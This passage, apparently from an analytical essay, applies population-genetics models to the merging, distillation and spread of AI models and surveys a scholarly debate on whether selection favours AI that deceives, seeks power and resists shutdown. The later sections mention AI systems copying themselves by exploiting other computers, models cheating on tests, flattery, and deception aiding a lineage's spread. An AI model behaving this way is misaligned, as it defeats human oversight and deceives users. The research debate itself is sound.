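A merged model can outperform its best parent when the parents' skills are complementary. On easier tasks, Gilestro's merged specialists scored 65% against 59% for the best parent with a small base model, and 87% against 81% with a larger one. Biologists call this the Fisher-Muller effect. Without merging, two useful traits that arise in different lineages compete, and one is lost.

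Merging fails when the parents have learned conflicting conventions, such as answering the same kind of question with "yes" or "no" in one model and with "1" or "2" in the other. Any answer the merged model gives to such a question is wrong by the standards of at least one parent. Across 39 pairs of specialist models, the number of questions on which the parents disagreed predicted the damage from merging moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.45), while the distance between their weights had no detectable relation to the damage.

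Gilestro also followed three lineages for six generations, with each lineage learning a new skill in each generation. When the lineages had to merge with one another every generation, accuracy fell from 65% to 27%. Lineages that never merged finished at 80%, and those that merged only if the result beat the unmerged parent finished at 79%. Conflicting conventions didn't explain when the collapse began, since accuracy also collapsed in lineages that had not yet encountered the conflict.

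Refusing and complying are conflicting answers to the same dangerous request. By Gilestro's argument, a merge between a model with safety training and one without it can't preserve both habits. The experiments used harmless conventions, so it is still unknown which habit would usually survive.

Distillation has another weakness. Each new model sees only a finite sample of its parent's output, and rare abilities may be missing from the sample by chance. Gilestro measures diversity as H, the probability that two items drawn at random from a model's knowledge differ. With n samples per generation, the expected diversity after t generations is

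H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/n)^t.

Adding m examples of real data to each generation stops the decline. If m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of it, and ten preserve 95%, regardless of the amount of model-written text. Preserving an individual ability takes far more real data. If an ability appears in one real example out of 10,000, a batch of 10,000 real examples has only a 63% chance of including it. Some actual networks lose diversity faster than these formulas predict, and others lose it more slowly.

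A safety behaviour that rarely comes up could disappear from a lineage in this way even if users would have rewarded it. Imperfect inheritance can therefore reverse the direction of change expected from r alone. But Gilestro's framework doesn't substitute for the replacement graph, because its basic "population" is the examples a model learns from, not the slots a model occupies.

### The graph changes during the contest

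Companies keep rewiring the network as app makers switch from exact model names to aliases and model developers restrict old models or redirect requests. Suppose a newcomer with r = 1.1 has won 40 of the 100 slots in a well-mixed market, which gives it a 98% chance of taking the rest. If every app then adopts the same alias, that chance becomes zero if the incumbent's developer controls the alias and 100% if the newcomer's developer does.

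No result for a fixed graph holds after a change this large. A simple fix is to recalculate from the current distribution of models whenever the graph changes. This works well if the changes are rare and public, as when a developer announces a new default, but badly if thousands of apps change their settings one by one, since nobody records those changes.

### New models arrive before old ones spread

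The formula for the fixation probability sets no limit on how long a takeover can last. The table shows the average time a successful variant with r = 1.1 takes to fill 100 slots when copying comes first. On the star, the variant starts in an outer slot. The times for the star are based on the approximation that the variant in the centre is replaced much faster than those in the outer slots, which is accurate to within a few per cent at this size.

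| An incumbent makes one copy per | Well mixed | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 53 days | 9 years |
| Week | 1 year | 64 years |
| Month | 4.4 years | 280 years |

With weekly copying, a takeover of the well-mixed market would barely fit within the average service life of 18.7 months in the retirement records. On the star, it would take longer than dozens of model generations. Even a variant that copies twice as fast as the incumbent would need about nine years on the star, compared with nine weeks in the well-mixed market.

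While a newcomer with r = 1.1 is rare, its expected share grows by about 10% in the time an incumbent takes to make one copy in the well-mixed market, and by only 0.2% on the star, where outer slots have to wait for the centre. (A star of bacterial groups doesn't have this handicap to the same degree, because each group also multiplies on its own.)

Suppose a new variant with r = 1.1 appears every month, slightly more often than Anthropic released new Opus models between February and September 2026. In the well-mixed market with weekly copying, about one eventual winner would be spreading at any time. On the star there would be about 130, which is impossible because they can't all take over the same 100 slots. Biologists call this competition between overlapping improvements clonal interference, and the standard formulas exclude it.

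The star nearly doubles a better variant's chance of eventually taking over, but it slows the spread of improvements about 47-fold. If improvements arrive faster than they can spread, the well-mixed market will improve faster than the star. Pattni and colleagues' model suits this case better because it allows for clonal interference. A variant's peak share and the time it spends near that peak are then more useful measures than its fixation probability.

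Some real changes are much faster than any in the table. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 took about six weeks to reach its 40% share on OpenRouter, so either its relative fitness was far above 1.1 or many apps switched to it together.

The lack of time matters less for traits than for variants. If every new release from the main developers has the same trait, such as flattery or reliable refusals, that trait can reach every slot even though each release is replaced long before it could do so itself.

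### Do AI systems evolve in the Darwinian sense?

The formulas don't depend on whether a farmer, a bacterium or a software company makes the copies, but researchers disagree about whether selection among AI systems is similar enough to natural selection to produce selfish behaviour.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that selection over many generations would favour AI agents that deceive people, gain power and resist being switched off. In this account, companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will adopt the most effective agents and copy their rivals' best designs. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better. Some developers may build considerate systems, but the paper argues that less considerate ones will outcompete them.

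Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but not that selfishness follows. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. The more that intelligent agents guide a process, the less it resembles blind selection. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility and obedience. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

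The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels take a position closer to Hendrycks's. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes and answers their objections to the comparison with domestication. They argue that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence what spreads. A developer may select for docility while a downstream platform selects for engagement. They add that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control other species.

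Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people, often without a plan, produced today's crops and dog breeds, and breeders' varied tastes make it less likely that everything converges on one selfish type. A model bred for engagement may harm people as cigarettes do, but the harm comes from its makers' pursuit of profit. Chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control.

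The distribution records mostly support Boudry's description, since people and companies still decide where nearly every copy goes, but they give less support to the reassurance he draws from it. In the simulated market that charged for tokens, wrong answers spread although nobody had asked for them, and OpenAI released a flattering model because its tests missed the problem. The argument from varied tastes is also plausible only on graphs where thousands of app makers choose for themselves. Under one-way distribution, a single breeder's mistake reaches everyone.

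Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even careful breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare, catastrophic failures. They point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. These copies weren't a product of evolution, but the ability to self-copy could make uncontrolled evolution possible. They want regulation before there is scientific certainty because the worst outcome is the collapse of human society.

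In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits, and that excessive caution can also do harm. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more of them. Boudry also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A deceptive animal's genes spread because the deception works, whereas a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

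That last claim is the weakest part of his case. In Dalla Riva's account, people retain, copy or abandon whole models and lineages, and OpenAI has retired models because usage was declining. If an agent keeps more customers by hiding unfinished work, deception helps its lineage spread, even though the agent wants nothing. Nobody has shown that this happens. Gray Swan's cheating rates and OpenRouter's rankings show only that a model can cheat often and still be popular.

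Both sides would prevent the release of self-replicating agents into the wild. They disagree about how close current systems are to becoming such agents, and neither has proposed a way to measure this. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone translates it into measurable thresholds. For hubs and routers, one possible measure is the share of copies that no person or company decided to make. Coding agents that choose and download models on their own may already have raised that share above zero.
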